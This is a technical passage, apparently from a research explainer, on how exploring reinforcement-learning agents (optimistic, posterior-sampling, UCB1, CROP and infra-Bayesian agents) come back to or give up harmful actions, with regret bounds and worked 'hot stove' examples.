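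Optimal policies can also differ after histories that are impossible under the hypothesis. For example, if the stove always burns under the hypothesis, any policy that leaves the stove alone is optimal. This includes "leave the stove alone, but if touching it is ever rewarded, touch it forever", because the second half never applies. The same freedom exists after histories that the policy itself would never bring about. Planning again from the current history removes most of this freedom, since the policy then has to be optimal from that point on. Hypotheses that leave part of the environment unspecified produce many more ties, so Kosoy's condition that the policy be "reasonable" matters more for them.

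### Hypotheses refuted in the middle of an epoch

The proposition also assumes that the agent is choosing a hypothesis at h. In the middle of an epoch, it is following one it chose earlier, which later observations may have refuted. Sunehag and Hutter's conservative agent ends the epoch when its hypothesis is refuted, but UCRL2 doesn't. If UCRL2 has touched the stove 50 times in earlier epochs, the doubling rule lets it touch the stove 50 more times before it chooses again, even if the first few burns make its current hypothesis implausible. For such an agent, the designer has to run the test on the plausible set from the start of the epoch.

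A sampling agent that keeps each draw for 459 steps, as in the earlier example, has the same problem. If the first burn was impossible under the drawn hypothesis, an optimal policy computed at the start of the epoch may do anything for the other 458 steps.

*Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes* (Boone and Gaujal, 2025) studies what the doubling rule does late in learning. In an experiment with KLUCRL, a relative of UCRL2 with tighter confidence sets, the agent's stretches of poor play grew longer as the run went on. The paper also proves a result about the moments when the agent drops a policy that was optimal from its current state and tries a worse one. With the doubling rule, in a broad class of environments, the expected regret over the next T steps grows in proportion to T.

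The proposed remedy is to end the epoch sooner. The agent chooses again once the count for its current state and action exceeds 1 + f(t) times its value at the start of the epoch, rather than waiting for a count to double. Here t is the step at which the epoch began, and f(t) shrinks towards zero as t grows. If f(t) = 1/√t and the epoch starts at step one million, an agent with 50 earlier touches can touch only once more before it chooses again.

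This works in general because the agent takes bad actions rarely, so their counts grow only like ln t. If f shrinks faster than 1/ln t, the allowance for a bad action eventually falls below one extra use, and the agent plans again each time it takes one. The regret over the T steps then grows like ln T. This result holds only in the long run, and it requires that the agent know in advance which transitions are impossible, or that none are. UCRL2-style worst-case bounds still hold as long as f shrinks no faster than 1/√t. Shrinking f does make the agent plan more often.

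### Whether the reward counts the harm

Optimal policies depend on the reward, so the test can't detect harms that the reward leaves out. Suppose an agent heats a house and earns 0.5 per step for burning dry wood and 0.6 for wet wood, whose smoke drifts into the neighbours' bedroom. If the reward doesn't count the smoke, the agent burns wet wood under every plausible hypothesis, including the true one. Further learning won't change this, because the agent has no mistaken belief to correct. If both kinds of wood earned 0.5, the agent's choice would depend on how it breaks ties.

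In the set-up used so far, the reward depends only on actions and observations, so it can account for smoke the agent never observes only through the action of burning wet wood. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a variant in which the agent doesn't perceive the reward but can estimate it at any time by an experiment, though the experiment may have drawbacks. Such a reward could count the smoke even when the agent can't see it. Somebody would still have to include the smoke in the reward, and the agent might have to check the bedroom to learn how bad the smoke is.

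### Three hypotheses about a stove

A small example shows the test at work over a lifetime of 2,000 steps. Leaving the stove alone pays 0.5 per step, and the agent has three hypotheses about touching it:

- H1, the true one: touching pays 0.
- H2: each touch pays 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0.
- H3: touching pays 0 during the first 1,000 steps and 1 afterwards.

The agent is optimistic and chooses again at every step. It adds up rewards without discounting and drops a hypothesis when its likelihood falls below 1% of the highest in the class.

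At the start, the agent can expect a total reward of 0.8 · 2,000 = 1,600 under H2, 1,500 under H3 (from leaving the stove alone for 1,000 steps and then touching it for 1,000), and 1,000 under H1. It therefore follows H2, touches the stove and burns its hand. H1 and H3 predicted the burn with certainty and H2 gave it a probability of 0.2, so the likelihood ratio of H2 falls to 0.2, then to 0.04 after a second burn and 0.008 after a third. The agent drops H2 and follows H3, so it leaves the stove alone until step 1,001. Touching the stove at that step gives no reward, which refutes H3.

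| Steps | Plausible hypotheses | Whose policy touches the stove | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | H1, H2, H3 | H2 | touches it every time |
| 4–1,000 | H1, H3 | none | leaves it alone |
| 1,001 | H1, H3 | H3 | touches it once |
| 1,002–2,000 | H1 | none | leaves it alone |

The agent touches the stove four times and ends with 998 points out of a possible 1,000. The proposition guarantees that it leaves the stove alone for the other 1,996 steps. Sunshine or a coin in its pocket would not change this, as long as the three hypotheses give such events the same probability, because the likelihood ratios would stay the same. The agent touches the stove again at step 1,001, although nothing has happened to make it more attractive, because H3 predicted from the beginning that this step would be different and no earlier observation could have tested that prediction.

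In this example, the agent would burn itself fewer times if it lived longer. Over 5,000 steps, H3 predicts 4,500 and H2 predicts 4,000, so the agent follows H3 first and first touches the stove at step 1,001. That burn refutes H3 and also counts against H2. Two more burns eliminate H2, for a total of three.

A posterior sampler that starts with equal probabilities and draws a hypothesis at every step would touch the stove between five and six times on average over the 2,000 steps. It never rules out H2, so the chance of another touch becomes very small but doesn't reach zero.

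If H2 were true, the optimist would lose it to bad luck with probability 0.008, when the first three touches all pay nothing.

### Random exploration

Many learning agents explore without using a hypothesis. An *ε-greedy* agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the best average so far. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) describes this as apparently the most widely used simple strategy for bandits in practice. With K actions, random exploration picks each action with probability ε/K per step. For two actions and ε = 0.01, that probability is 0.005, so random exploration makes the agent touch the stove about 10 times in 2,000 steps.

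The difference between ten touches and four is modest, but it grows with time. Over 200,000 steps, the ε-greedy agent would burn its hand about 1,000 times and the optimistic agent only three times. According to the survey, a constant ε keeps the agent acting at random even after it has learned a lot. The proposition doesn't apply to such an agent, because some of its actions don't come from any hypothesis's policy.

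Letting ε shrink over time keeps regret low, but the agent still sometimes touches the stove at random. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) analyses an agent that explores with probability roughly t^(−1/3) at step t, and bounds its regret after t steps by roughly t^(2/3). If we ignore a slowly growing factor, such an agent with two actions touches the stove at random about 120 times in the first 2,000 steps and about 7,500 times in the first million.

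Random exploration can also be slow to find something good. If H3 were true, the agent with ε = 0.01 would burn its hand about five times in the first 1,000 steps. It would then need six touches that yield gold to raise the stove's average above 0.5. At one touch every 200 steps, that would take about 1,200 steps, which is more than it has left. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves that, when a bandit's rewards change partway through, ε-greedy's worst-case regret is at least an eighth of the number of rounds. The optimist would find the gold at step 1,001 because H3 is on its list. Without H3, it would leave the stove alone for the rest of its life.

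### What low regret leaves open

Matolcsi showed with another example how little a regret guarantee says about individual actions. An agent can play X, which costs nothing, or Y, which costs 1, whatever it observes. Each observation is a 0 or a 1 and has no effect on the loss. The agent should obviously always play X. Its hypothesis class contains only bandits, and it uses this policy:

*Start with Y, and keep playing Y as long as the observations read 010101… After the first deviation, play X forever.*

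In a bandit, the policy soon stops playing Y. If 0 and 1 are equally likely after Y, each observation breaks the pattern with probability 1/2, so the agent plays Y twice on average. Its regret is

(1 − γ) · (1 + γ/2 + γ²/4 + …) = (1 − γ) / (1 − γ/2)

which is about 0.02 at γ = 0.99 and goes to zero as γ goes to 1. Matolcsi gives this as the worst case. A bandit in which 1 has a probability of about 0.27 is in fact slightly worse, with 2.15 plays of Y on average, but the regret still vanishes. The policy therefore learns the class of bandits in the full sense of the definition.

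In an environment that produces 010101… forever, the agent plays Y at every step and suffers the maximum loss of 1 at every γ. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because no bandit produces that sequence for long, so the environment is outside the class. A little noise in the observations may not prevent this loss. Matolcsi gives a second policy that plays Y as long as, after n steps, the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by at most √n and at most √n pairs of neighbouring observations are equal. This policy also has vanishing regret in every bandit.

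A larger class of environments prevents this failure but allows others. An environment with two hidden states can produce 010101…, so a policy that learns all environments with finitely many hidden states, each reachable from every other, can't keep failing on that sequence. But it may fail on a sequence with 1s at square-free positions and 0s elsewhere. A number is square-free if no square larger than 1 divides it, so the sequence starts 1110111001. Every environment in the larger class assigns a vanishing probability to a long stretch of this sequence, so a policy can play Y throughout that stretch while adding almost no regret.

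Matolcsi finds such policies contrived, and it is hard to see why anyone would write one. He is concerned about the cases the guarantee excludes. Failing on an arbitrary random string would be harmless, because the agent would hardly ever encounter it. But the square-free numbers follow a simple rule, so a real environment might well produce them even though every hypothesis the agent has assigns them an extremely low probability.

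The proposition doesn't follow from low regret, because regret is an average over histories, weighted by how probable each is in some environment of the class. A policy can take any action after a sufficiently improbable history and still have low regret. The proposition restricts the action after *every* history because it describes how the agent chooses. In Matolcsi's example, X is the better action under every bandit, so an agent that plans from the current history with a bandit hypothesis will play X in the 010101… environment too, even though it has no good explanation for what it sees.

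The proposition also does not imply low regret. An agent that always followed the *least* promising plausible hypothesis would satisfy it. In the stove example, this agent would follow H1, never touch the stove, and so never find out whether H2 is true.

### Guarantees that count mistakes

Other common guarantees have similar gaps. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) defines a weak form of optimality that requires only the agent's average performance to approach the best possible. It notes that such an agent may make infinitely many bad mistakes, as long as they take up a share of the time that shrinks toward zero. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) makes the same point about regret with a medical example. A few severe complications can produce the same regret as many minor side effects, and an algorithm with an optimal regret bound could still give infinitely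 many patients the worst possible treatment.

They also prove that low regret sometimes requires repeated mistakes. Suppose leaving the stove alone gives an average reward of 0.5, touching it gives 0.4, and an agent eventually stops touching it for good. In another bandit, where touching gives 0.6, the agent has some chance of seeing the same outcomes and also stopping. After that, it loses an average of 0.1 per step, so its expected regret grows in proportion to time. An agent whose average expected regret goes to zero in all two-action bandits must therefore keep trying both actions. This agrees with the proposition, since an agent that keeps its regret low across so large a class must always consider possible some hypothesis under which touching the stove is better.

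Dann and colleagues propose a stronger guarantee, Uniform-PAC. With high probability, the number of times the agent falls short by more than ε must stay below a fixed bound, for every ε at once, so the agent doesn't keep making such mistakes forever. But the guarantee only covers environments in the class, and Matolcsi's first policy satisfies it while still playing Y forever in the 010101… environment. In any bandit, the first ten observations follow the pattern with probability at most 1/4⁵, or about 0.001, so the agent plays Y at most ten times with probability at least 99.9%.

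### When every hypothesis is wrong

The proposition holds even when the true environment is outside the hypothesis class, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent behaves well. In the 010101… example, the agent knows the payoffs of X and Y. If it has to learn them using hypotheses that are all false, a hypothesis that favours the harmful action may remain plausible forever.

Suppose the agent receives noisy rewards for touching either a warm wall, which gives an average reward of 0.5, or a hot stove, which gives an average of 0. In all its hypotheses, the average reward is proportional to warmth. The stove is twice as warm as the wall, so if warmth is good at all, these hypotheses predict more reward from the stove. After many burns, the agent's best estimate is that warmth is worth almost nothing. But its confidence range still includes positive values, so the most promising hypothesis in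 that range always predicts more reward from the stove. The agent keeps burning its hand because it can't represent a little warmth being good and a lot being bad.

Linear bandit algorithms, which assume that reward is a weighted sum of an action's features, can fail in this way. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) notes that their regret can grow in proportion to time when nothing limits the linear model's error. It adds that suitable optimistic algorithms still do well if the model's error for each action is less than half the amount by which that action falls short of the best. The stove violates this condition because it is only 0.5 worse than the wall, but a model that is right about the wall predicts a reward of 1 for the stove, which is off by 1.

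*The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) shows that UCB algorithms tuned for the lowest expected regret can do far worse than the theory predicts when their assumptions about the rewards are slightly wrong. Even when the assumptions are correct, these algorithms have rare runs with enormous regret, despite the low average. More exploration reduces both problems, so an agent that tries the stove a little more often may be less likely to end up badly wrong about it.

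## How often the agent goes back to an action that proved bad

UCB1 never gives up on the stove for good, even when all its assumptions hold. Suppose leaving the stove alone pays 1 with probability 0.9 and touching it pays 1 with probability 0.1, and that both otherwise pay 0. After a few thousand steps, the agent has left the stove alone so often that the index for doing so is close to 0.9. If it has touched the stove n times, with an average reward near 0.1, it touches it again when

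0.1 + √(2 ln t / n) > 0.9, that is, when n < 2 ln t / 0.64.

Since ln t grows without limit, any number of touches eventually becomes too few to rule out the hypothesis that touching yields more than 0.9. The hypothesis then becomes plausible again, although nothing new has happened at the stove. By this formula, the agent has touched the stove about 29 times by step 10,000 and 43 times by step 1,000,000. The other action's remaining margin lowers the first figure to about 26. Boone (2023), in *The Sliding Regret in Stochastic Bandits*, proves that UCB1's actual count, divided by the formula's value, tends to 1 with probability 1 as t grows.

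The agent also tries the bad action less and less often. The n-th try comes at around step e^(0.32n), so the step count grows by about 38% from one try to the next. After a try at step one million, the agent waits about 380,000 steps before the next one.

### The fewest touches a good algorithm can manage

The proven upper bound for UCB1 is four times the typical count. A proof has to allow for an observed average that is too high by a full margin, and the index adds a second margin to that average. The proof can therefore rule out a touch only when the two margins together are smaller than the gap of 0.8. This requires each margin to be half as wide as in the typical case, which takes four times as many observations. *Bounded Regret for Finite-Armed Structured Bandits* (Lattimore and Munos, 2014) gives a bound of 8 ln t / 0.64 touches for margins as wide as UCB1's, plus a small constant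 for the occasions when a true average lies outside its margin.

There is also a lower bound. In 1985, as *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* recounts, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that any algorithm that does well on all bandits must take each inferior action at least logarithmically often. "Doing well" means that its regret grows more slowly than any power of T, whichever bandit it faces. For rewards of 0 or 1, the minimum is about ln T / k, where k measures how much one touch tells the agent on average:

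k = 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 1.76

| Touches | By step 10,000 | By step 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1, proven upper bound | 115 | 173 |
| UCB1, typical | 29 | 43 |
| Lai and Robbins lower bound | 5 | 8 |

The lower bound describes the limit of large T, so the last row is only a guide at these lengths.

As Dann and colleagues argued in explaining repeated mistakes, an agent that stops touching the stove for good might also stop in a bandit where touching is better. If touching gave an average reward slightly above 0.9, a typical record of n touches from the original bandit would be about e^(−1.76n) times as probable as it is in the original. An agent that stops after such a record would therefore miss the better action in the second bandit for roughly T · e^(−1.76n) steps on average. If n stays fixed, this number grows in proportion to T. To keep it from growing, n has to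 be at least ln T / 1.76.

In the long run, posterior sampling reaches this minimum, so it touches the stove about a fifth as often as UCB1. Most of the difference arises because UCB1's margin is twice as wide as it needs to be, even for rewards that vary as much as possible, which alone quadruples the number of touches. The rest arises because rewards that are nearly always 0 or nearly always 1 vary less, so they need an even narrower margin. A variant called KL-UCB corrects the margin for both and also reaches the minimum.

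These formulas fail when two actions are almost equally good. *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (Kalvit and Zeevi, 2021) derives how often UCB1 takes each action in that case. By its limiting formula, UCB1 takes an action that is 0.03 worse than the other in about 28% of the first 10,000 steps. This share is nearly the same in every long run, but with posterior sampling it can vary enormously. In 20,000 simulated runs with two identical actions, UCB1 split its 10,000 choices roughly in half, while posterior sampling gave one action anything from almost none of them to almost all. Posterior sampling returns to a clearly bad action less often than UCB1 does, but it is hard to predict how often a particular agent using it will take a slightly bad one.

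### Returns that come in bursts

Two agents with the same number of touches can still spread them differently over time. To measure this, Boone defines the *sliding regret* for a window of T steps:

SliReg(T) = lim sup, as t → ∞, of [ T · μ* − (μ(a at step t+1) + … + μ(a at step t+T)) ]

Here μ* is the average reward of the best action, and μ(a) is the average reward of the action taken. The sliding regret is the largest loss over T consecutive steps that keeps recurring, however long the agent runs. An algorithm with low regret in every bandit must keep trying the bad action, touching the stove. If that action's average reward is 0.8 below the best action's, the sliding regret is at least 0.8 and at most 0.8 · T, the loss from touching the stove at all T steps.

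Boone proves, for two actions with rewards of 0 or 1, that late bursts of the worse action are as short as possible under posterior sampling and as long as possible under UCB1. However long UCB1 has been running, it will still at some point take the worse action ten times in a row, or a hundred. The same holds for KL-UCB and several other rules that choose the action with the highest index. In the long run, KL-UCB takes the worse action as rarely as posterior sampling does, so the bursts can't be due to how often it takes that action overall.

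Bursts of touches come from how the index reacts to a lucky touch. After 43 touches, one that gives a reward of 1 raises the stove's average by about 0.02 and narrows its margin by only 0.009, so the index rises and the agent touches the stove again at once. In the long run, a burst continues roughly until the average reward within it has fallen to the midpoint between the two actions' true averages. A posterior sampler in the same position touches the stove with probability of about 1/t at step t, and a few recent outcomes hardly change this. The chance of two touches within one window is then of order 1/t². Single touches recur forever because the sum of 1/t over all t grows without limit, but pairs eventually stop because the sum of 1/t² is finite.

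For something as bad as the stove, the theorem has little practical effect. The midpoint is 0.5 and a touch gives no reward 90% of the time, so most bursts are a single touch, and the average is about 1.1. Fewer than one return in a thousand starts a run of ten touches. The returns also grow so far apart that a thousand of them would take more than 10¹⁰⁰ steps. Boone also notes that very long bursts are extremely rare.

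Bursts of bad choices matter more when the bad action is nearly as good as the best. Boone simulated 10,000 runs of a bandit with average rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 and measured the regret over the 100 steps after each return to the worse action. UCB1's results settled near the theoretical prediction, which works out to nine or ten bad choices per return, compared with one for posterior sampling. If the actions are drugs and each step is a patient, several patients in a row get the worse drug, and a patient who knew this could delay treatment until the burst ended.

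### When the returns can end

The agent has to keep returning to the stove because it learns nothing about touching it by leaving it alone. But if its hypotheses connect the two actions, leaving the stove alone may provide the missing evidence. Suppose the agent has only two hypotheses. In the first, leaving the stove alone gives an average reward of 0.9 and touching it gives 0.1. In the second, leaving it alone gives 0.5 and touching it gives 1. If the first is true, each time the agent leaves the stove alone adds evidence against the second, and the agent can stop touching it. But if the second hypothesis instead had averages of 0.9 and 1, both would predict the same rewards for leaving the stove alone, and the agent could tell them apart only by touching it again.

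In *Crush Optimism with Pessimism*, Jun and Zhang (2020) call a hypothesis *competing* if it agrees with the truth about the reward of the truly best action but ranks another action higher. If a finite list contains no hypothesis competing with the true one, an algorithm can keep its total expected regret below a fixed bound, so the expected number of bad actions is also finite. If the list does contain one, regret must grow at least as fast as ln T.

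Lattimore and Munos had already shown that an optimistic agent can achieve bounded regret. Their algorithm, UCB-S, is UCB1 except that it discards combinations of averages that the known structure rules out. In one of their examples, a company decides every week whether to pay for advertising. Not advertising has a known return of 0, while the return on advertising is unknown. If advertising is profitable, the total expected regret is finite, because the company keeps observing the return on advertising while using it. If advertising loses money, the regret grows like ln T. The hot stove is like advertising that loses money, because the better action gives no information about the worse one.

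How often the agent returns to a bad action also depends on the plausibility test. Jun and Zhang count a hypothesis as plausible if it fits the data within some margin of the best-fitting one. The margin grows like ln t, so a hypothesis that the agent has ruled out can become plausible again. If there is no competitor, evidence against the false hypotheses grows in proportion to t, faster than the margin. Sunehag and Hutter use a fixed threshold, which rules out a hypothesis permanently. This ends the returns, but the agent runs a fixed risk of having ruled out the true hypothesis, and its expected regret can grow in proportion to time.

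Optimism is often inefficient when the hypotheses are connected. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) notes that UCB's regret in such problems can be exponentially larger than the best achievable. Jun and Zhang illustrate this with a "cheating code" example that has 1,024 ordinary actions. One has an average reward of 1 and the others have an average reward of 1 − ε, with ε = 1/32. For each of the others, a competing hypothesis puts its average reward at 1 + ε. Ten further actions give a reward of either 0 or 0.5, and together they encode the number of the best action in binary.

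An optimistic agent never tries the code actions, because no hypothesis makes one of them the best action. Instead, it tests each of the 1,023 inferior actions separately, which incurs regret of at least about 16,000 · ln T when the noise has variance 1. Reading the code would take about 8 · ln T trials of each code action and incur regret of at most 80 · ln T.

Jun and Zhang's algorithm, CROP (short for "CRush Optimism with Pessimism"), reads the code. Leaving aside two special cases, it does the following at each step:

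1. Keep the hypotheses whose squared prediction error is close enough to the lowest on the list.
2. If they all recommend the same action, take it.
3. Otherwise, find the most promising hypothesis. Then, among those that recommend a different action, find the one that promises least.
4. Take the actions that would most cheaply distinguish this pessimistic hypothesis from its competitors.

These trials refute the more promising hypotheses if the pessimistic one is true, and otherwise either refute the pessimistic one or remove the more promising ones. An agent that follows the best-fitting hypothesis instead can get stuck. In one of Jun and Zhang's examples, the best-fitting hypothesis agrees with the true one about the action it recommends, so the agent can repeat that action forever without finding its mistake. Other efficient algorithms avoid this by trying every action a slowly growing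 number of times, but then their regret can't stay bounded. CROP has no such forced trials. When the true hypothesis has no competitor, step 2 eventually applies almost all the time and the total expected regret is finite.

CROP is efficient, but it takes the code actions, which are by far the worst available, although no hypothesis recommends them. Kosoy's argument therefore does not cover CROP, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rule out harmful actions. Such an agent might touch a hot stove because it would learn something about the oven from the burn. It can also do much worse than an optimist early on. In the example above, the optimist loses at most 1/32 per step, so for roughly the first 12,000 to 26,000 steps it stays ahead of an agent that reads the code. Jun and Zhang cite an experiment in which an algorithm with the best possible long-run regret did worse than an optimistic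 one for about 2,000 steps.

### Rare bad runs and changing stoves

The counts so far describe typical runs or averages, but Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025), in *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*, summarise how bad the exceptions found by Fan and Glynn can be. For bandit algorithms tuned to the Lai and Robbins minimum, the probability of a regret above x can fall only about as fast as 1/x, up to the largest regret possible, so a regret ten times larger is only about ten times rarer. This is about as heavy a tail as an average of order ln T allows. In such a run, the better action gives a few poor results early on. The agent switches to the worse action and tries the better one again only at long intervals, so it takes a very long time to collect the data that would correct the error.

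Wider margins make long runs of choosing a bad action by mistake rarer, but they make the agent try that action more often on average. Khodadadian and Moharrami study an optimistic agent in MDPs that restart after a fixed number of steps. They replace the logarithm in the margin with K^α, where K is the number of rounds and the designer picks α between 0 and 1. The failure term in their bound then shrinks like e^(−2μK^α), with μ a positive constant, while their bound on the average regret grows like K^α. Applied to the stove, a margin of √(√T / n) would mean about 156 touches in 10,000 steps, compared with 29 under UCB1.

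Returning seldom can also lose reward if the stove changes. Suppose that just after UCB1 touches it at around step one million, the stove starts giving a reward of 1 every time. The agent may not touch it again for another 380,000 steps, and it loses 0.1 at each of them. Once it does touch the stove, the reward raises the stove's index and the agent keeps touching it. The general argument in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* starts from the same observation. An agent that takes an action only about ln T times in T steps must leave it alone for some stretch of at least about T/ln T steps, and one change at the start of that stretch can go unnoticed until the end.

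The paper then shows that a single change in the rewards can do more harm, making UCB's regret grow in proportion to T. In its example, two actions give zero reward for 190 rounds, after which one gives 0.38 and the other gives 1. UCB discovers the improvement in the 0.38 action, whose index stays above the other's for the rest of the run. The long record of zeros keeps the agent from trying the action that now gives 1.

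An agent that forgets its old data at regular intervals checks bad actions again, but it also has to relearn what it knew. If UCB1 restarted every 10,000 steps, it would touch an unchanging stove about 2,900 times in a million steps instead of 43. The paper proves that for any algorithm with K actions and d restarts, there is an unchanging bandit on which its regret is at least √(KdT)/20. Even with restarts, UCB's worst-case regret after a change grows in proportion to T.

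### The Morse-code promises

In the cases so far, the agent either returns to a bad action less and less often or finds out that the world has changed. Matolcsi describes an agent that keeps taking a bad action because whenever one reason for taking it fails, the agent finds another. Action X has a loss of 0 and action Y has a loss of 1. Observation 1 adds a loss of 10 and observation 0 adds none. The actions don't affect the observations, so the agent should always take X, but it doesn't know this.

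The agent then notices that the observations spell out a message in Morse code. According to the message, the agent's actions have made no difference so far, but if it plays Y until turn 1,000, it will get 1,000 turns of the observation 0. The agent complies but does not get the promised observations. A new message contains an apology and the same offer for turn 10,000, and so on.

Matolcsi's agent weighs its hypotheses by probability and picks the policy with the best average result. For every deadline, its prior includes a hypothesis in which the message for that deadline is true, and such messages are very improbable under all its other hypotheses. After a few repetitions of a message, the agent therefore gives the current promise a probability of at least one half. Matolcsi estimates that the agent accepts a promise made at turn t and due at turn 10t as long as 5 · γ^(9t) > 1, which holds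 until about turn ln 5 / (9(1 − γ)), or turn 17,900 at γ = 0.99999. So it accepts the promise made at turn 10,000 and plays Y until turn 100,000, by which time 63% of its lifetime's total weight has passed. None of its hypotheses contains a trap and the class is learnable, but the guarantee fails because the true environment, in which the messages are always false, is not in the class.

Adding the environment where every promise is false to the class helps the averaging agent. If that environment has a prior probability of 1/2 and the promises have 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, the first promise has a 25% chance of being true. The second has a 17% chance once the first has failed, and the third has a 10% chance once both have failed. At γ = 0.99999, the third promise would need a probability of about 23% to be worth accepting, so the agent stops complying at turn 10,000. With any fixed prior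 of this kind, the total prior probability of the remaining promises shrinks as promises fail, while the prior probability that all are false stays the same.

An optimist with the same hypotheses also accepts the third promise. Until a promise's deadline passes, the hypotheses that it is true and that it is false predict the same observations, so no test based on likelihood alone can separate them. The optimist follows the hypothesis that predicts more reward and plays Y until turn 100,000, after which discounting makes the next promise worthless. A test that also used the prior would exclude the later promises, but this would protect the agent very little, because each promise lasts ten times as long as the one before. If the test dropped hypotheses less than 1% as probable as the most probable one, six promises would still pass, and the sixth runs until turn 100,000,000.

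Each time a posterior sampler draws a hypothesis, it would have only a 17% chance of following the second promise. If it draws several times before the deadline, it will probably play X at least once, and after that the promise no longer gives it a reason to play Y. A UCB1 agent can't represent the promise. If the observations after X and Y are the same on average, it goes back to Y only about 3,300 times in the first million turns. But it would also miss the reward if a promise were true.

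A larger hypothesis class can also protect the optimist. Suppose each promise has a rival hypothesis, under which the agent gets the same reward at the same deadline by playing X and ignoring the message. Both fit the observations equally well, but the rival predicts a higher total because playing X loses no reward. The optimist therefore plays X, and does so again when the reward fails to arrive and a new message appears. The messages can lure it into playing Y only if some plausible hypothesis predicts more reward for Y than any plausible hypothesis predicts for X. However, if a message were true, the agent would find out only after ruling out the hypotheses that predict more reward for X.

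## Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

The Morse-code messages could fool the agent because its hypothesis class did not include the true environment. A designer can add the true environment in a toy example, but not in the real world. An exact description of the real world would have an astronomically large number of states, as Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, and working out its predictions would take far more computation than the agent has.

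Other learners cause a second difficulty. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes it with two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it. If Bob learns with a strategy outside the class, Alice's assumption about him is false, however large the class is. The grain of truth problem is the open question of whether some natural class contains its own learners.

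One could instead assume that the best hypothesis is approximately right and let the regret bound grow with its error. This usually requires the hypothesis to be a good approximation everywhere, and Appel and Kosoy object that realistic approximations tend to be accurate only in particular regions. One could also assume nothing about the environment and only try to do as well as the best policy on a given list. This works for bandits when the list is short, but the regret bound grows with the square root of the list's length, and there are impossibility results for infinite lists.

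### Ranges of probabilities

Infra-Bayesianism allows imprecise hypotheses, which describe only part of how the environment behaves. After each action, an imprecise hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions over the next observation, and the true distribution may be any member of the set. Which member it is may change each time, depending on everything that has happened so far. One imprecise hypothesis therefore represents a set of environments.

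Matolcsi gives an example with three possible observations. The hypothesis says that observation 1 has a probability between 17% and 31% if the agent takes action X, and that observations 2 and 3 are equally probable if it takes Y. Suppose observation 1 brings a loss of 1 and the others bring no loss. The agent judges each action by the worst case that the hypothesis allows. For X, that is an expected loss of 0.31. For Y, it is 1, because observations 2 and 3 could both have zero probability, which would make observation 1 certain. The agent therefore takes X.

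People sometimes choose this way. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) cites the Ellsberg paradox, in which subjects price bets that pay $100 if a ball of a given colour is drawn from an urn. They pay less when they don't know the mix of red and black balls than when they know it is half and half, whichever colour the bet is on. No single probability of red explains this, because the fair prices of the two bets would then add up to $100. If the share of red balls can be anything from 40% to 60%, each bet is worth $40 in the worst case.

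The sets have to be closed and convex, meaning that they contain their own boundary and every mixture of their members. This requirement doesn't change the worst case, because adding mixtures never makes it worse. The worst-case rule also makes the problem a game against an adversary who knows the agent's policy and picks the member of the set that is worst for the agent. Matolcsi calls this adversary Murphy. Kosoy's thesis treats the adversary as a mathematical device for being careful about what the agent can't predict, so the agent doesn't have to believe that anyone is trying to harm it.

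Regret has to change as well. For a policy π and an imprecise hypothesis Θ, it is

Regret(π, Θ, γ) = max over e in Θ of E[L(γ) under π in e] − min over π′ of ( max over e in Θ of E[L(γ) under π′ in e] )

where e runs over the environments that Θ allows. The second term is the best result that any policy can guarantee if Θ is all it knows. Learnability keeps its earlier definition, with this regret in place of the ordinary one. Matolcsi shows that every class of imprecise bandits is learnable, by the same method as for ordinary bandits. Kosoy has also proved it for environments with finitely many hidden states, provided that the agent can get from any state to any other whatever the adversary does.

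### What a partial hypothesis adds

When hypotheses are precise, a guarantee covers only environments in the class. Imprecise hypotheses extend it to every environment that fits at least one of them, including many that the agent could never have written down.

The square-free sequence from earlier shows the difference. Suppose that observation 1 adds 10 to the loss, observation 0 adds nothing, and playing Y instead of X adds 1. No environment with finitely many states produces the sequence, but it fits the simple partial hypothesis that every fourth and every ninth observation is 0, with the rest unspecified. Under this hypothesis the adversary can make two thirds of the observations 1, so the lowest loss the agent can guarantee is about 6.67 per turn. In the actual sequence 61% of the observations are 1, so an agent that always played Y would lose 6.08 + 1 = 7.08 per turn, 0.41 more than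 it could guarantee. If the hypothesis is in the agent's class, a policy with low regret can't do this badly on the sequence.

The agent only needed a rule that covers most of what makes the square-free numbers mild, not one that generates them. Matolcsi thinks the theory's main hope is that a fairly narrow class of partial hypotheses might similarly come close enough to any environment the agent is likely to meet. But he doubts that anyone can say precisely which environments those are.

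### How good luck loosens the standard

The same calculation can also give the opposite result. Suppose the agent's hypothesis class contains only imprecise bandits and the agent observes the sequence 010101… Half the observations are 1, so a policy that plays Y for as long as the pattern lasts loses 5 + 1 = 6 per turn. If a bandit hypothesis keeps the probability of a 1 below 99%, the pattern soon breaks and the policy switches to X. If it allows a higher probability, the adversary prefers to produce 1s nearly all the time, and the agent loses at least 9.9 per turn. The foolish policy has little regret under either kind of hypothesis, so the guarantee permits it.

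Low regret under a true hypothesis only ensures that the agent loses no more than the best amount it could guarantee under that hypothesis. If the environment is less harmful than the worst case, the agent may waste the difference. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and Appel and Kosoy note that the agent must then do about as well as the most favourable of them guarantees. The agent may therefore waste the gap between that guarantee and what a sensible agent would actually lose.

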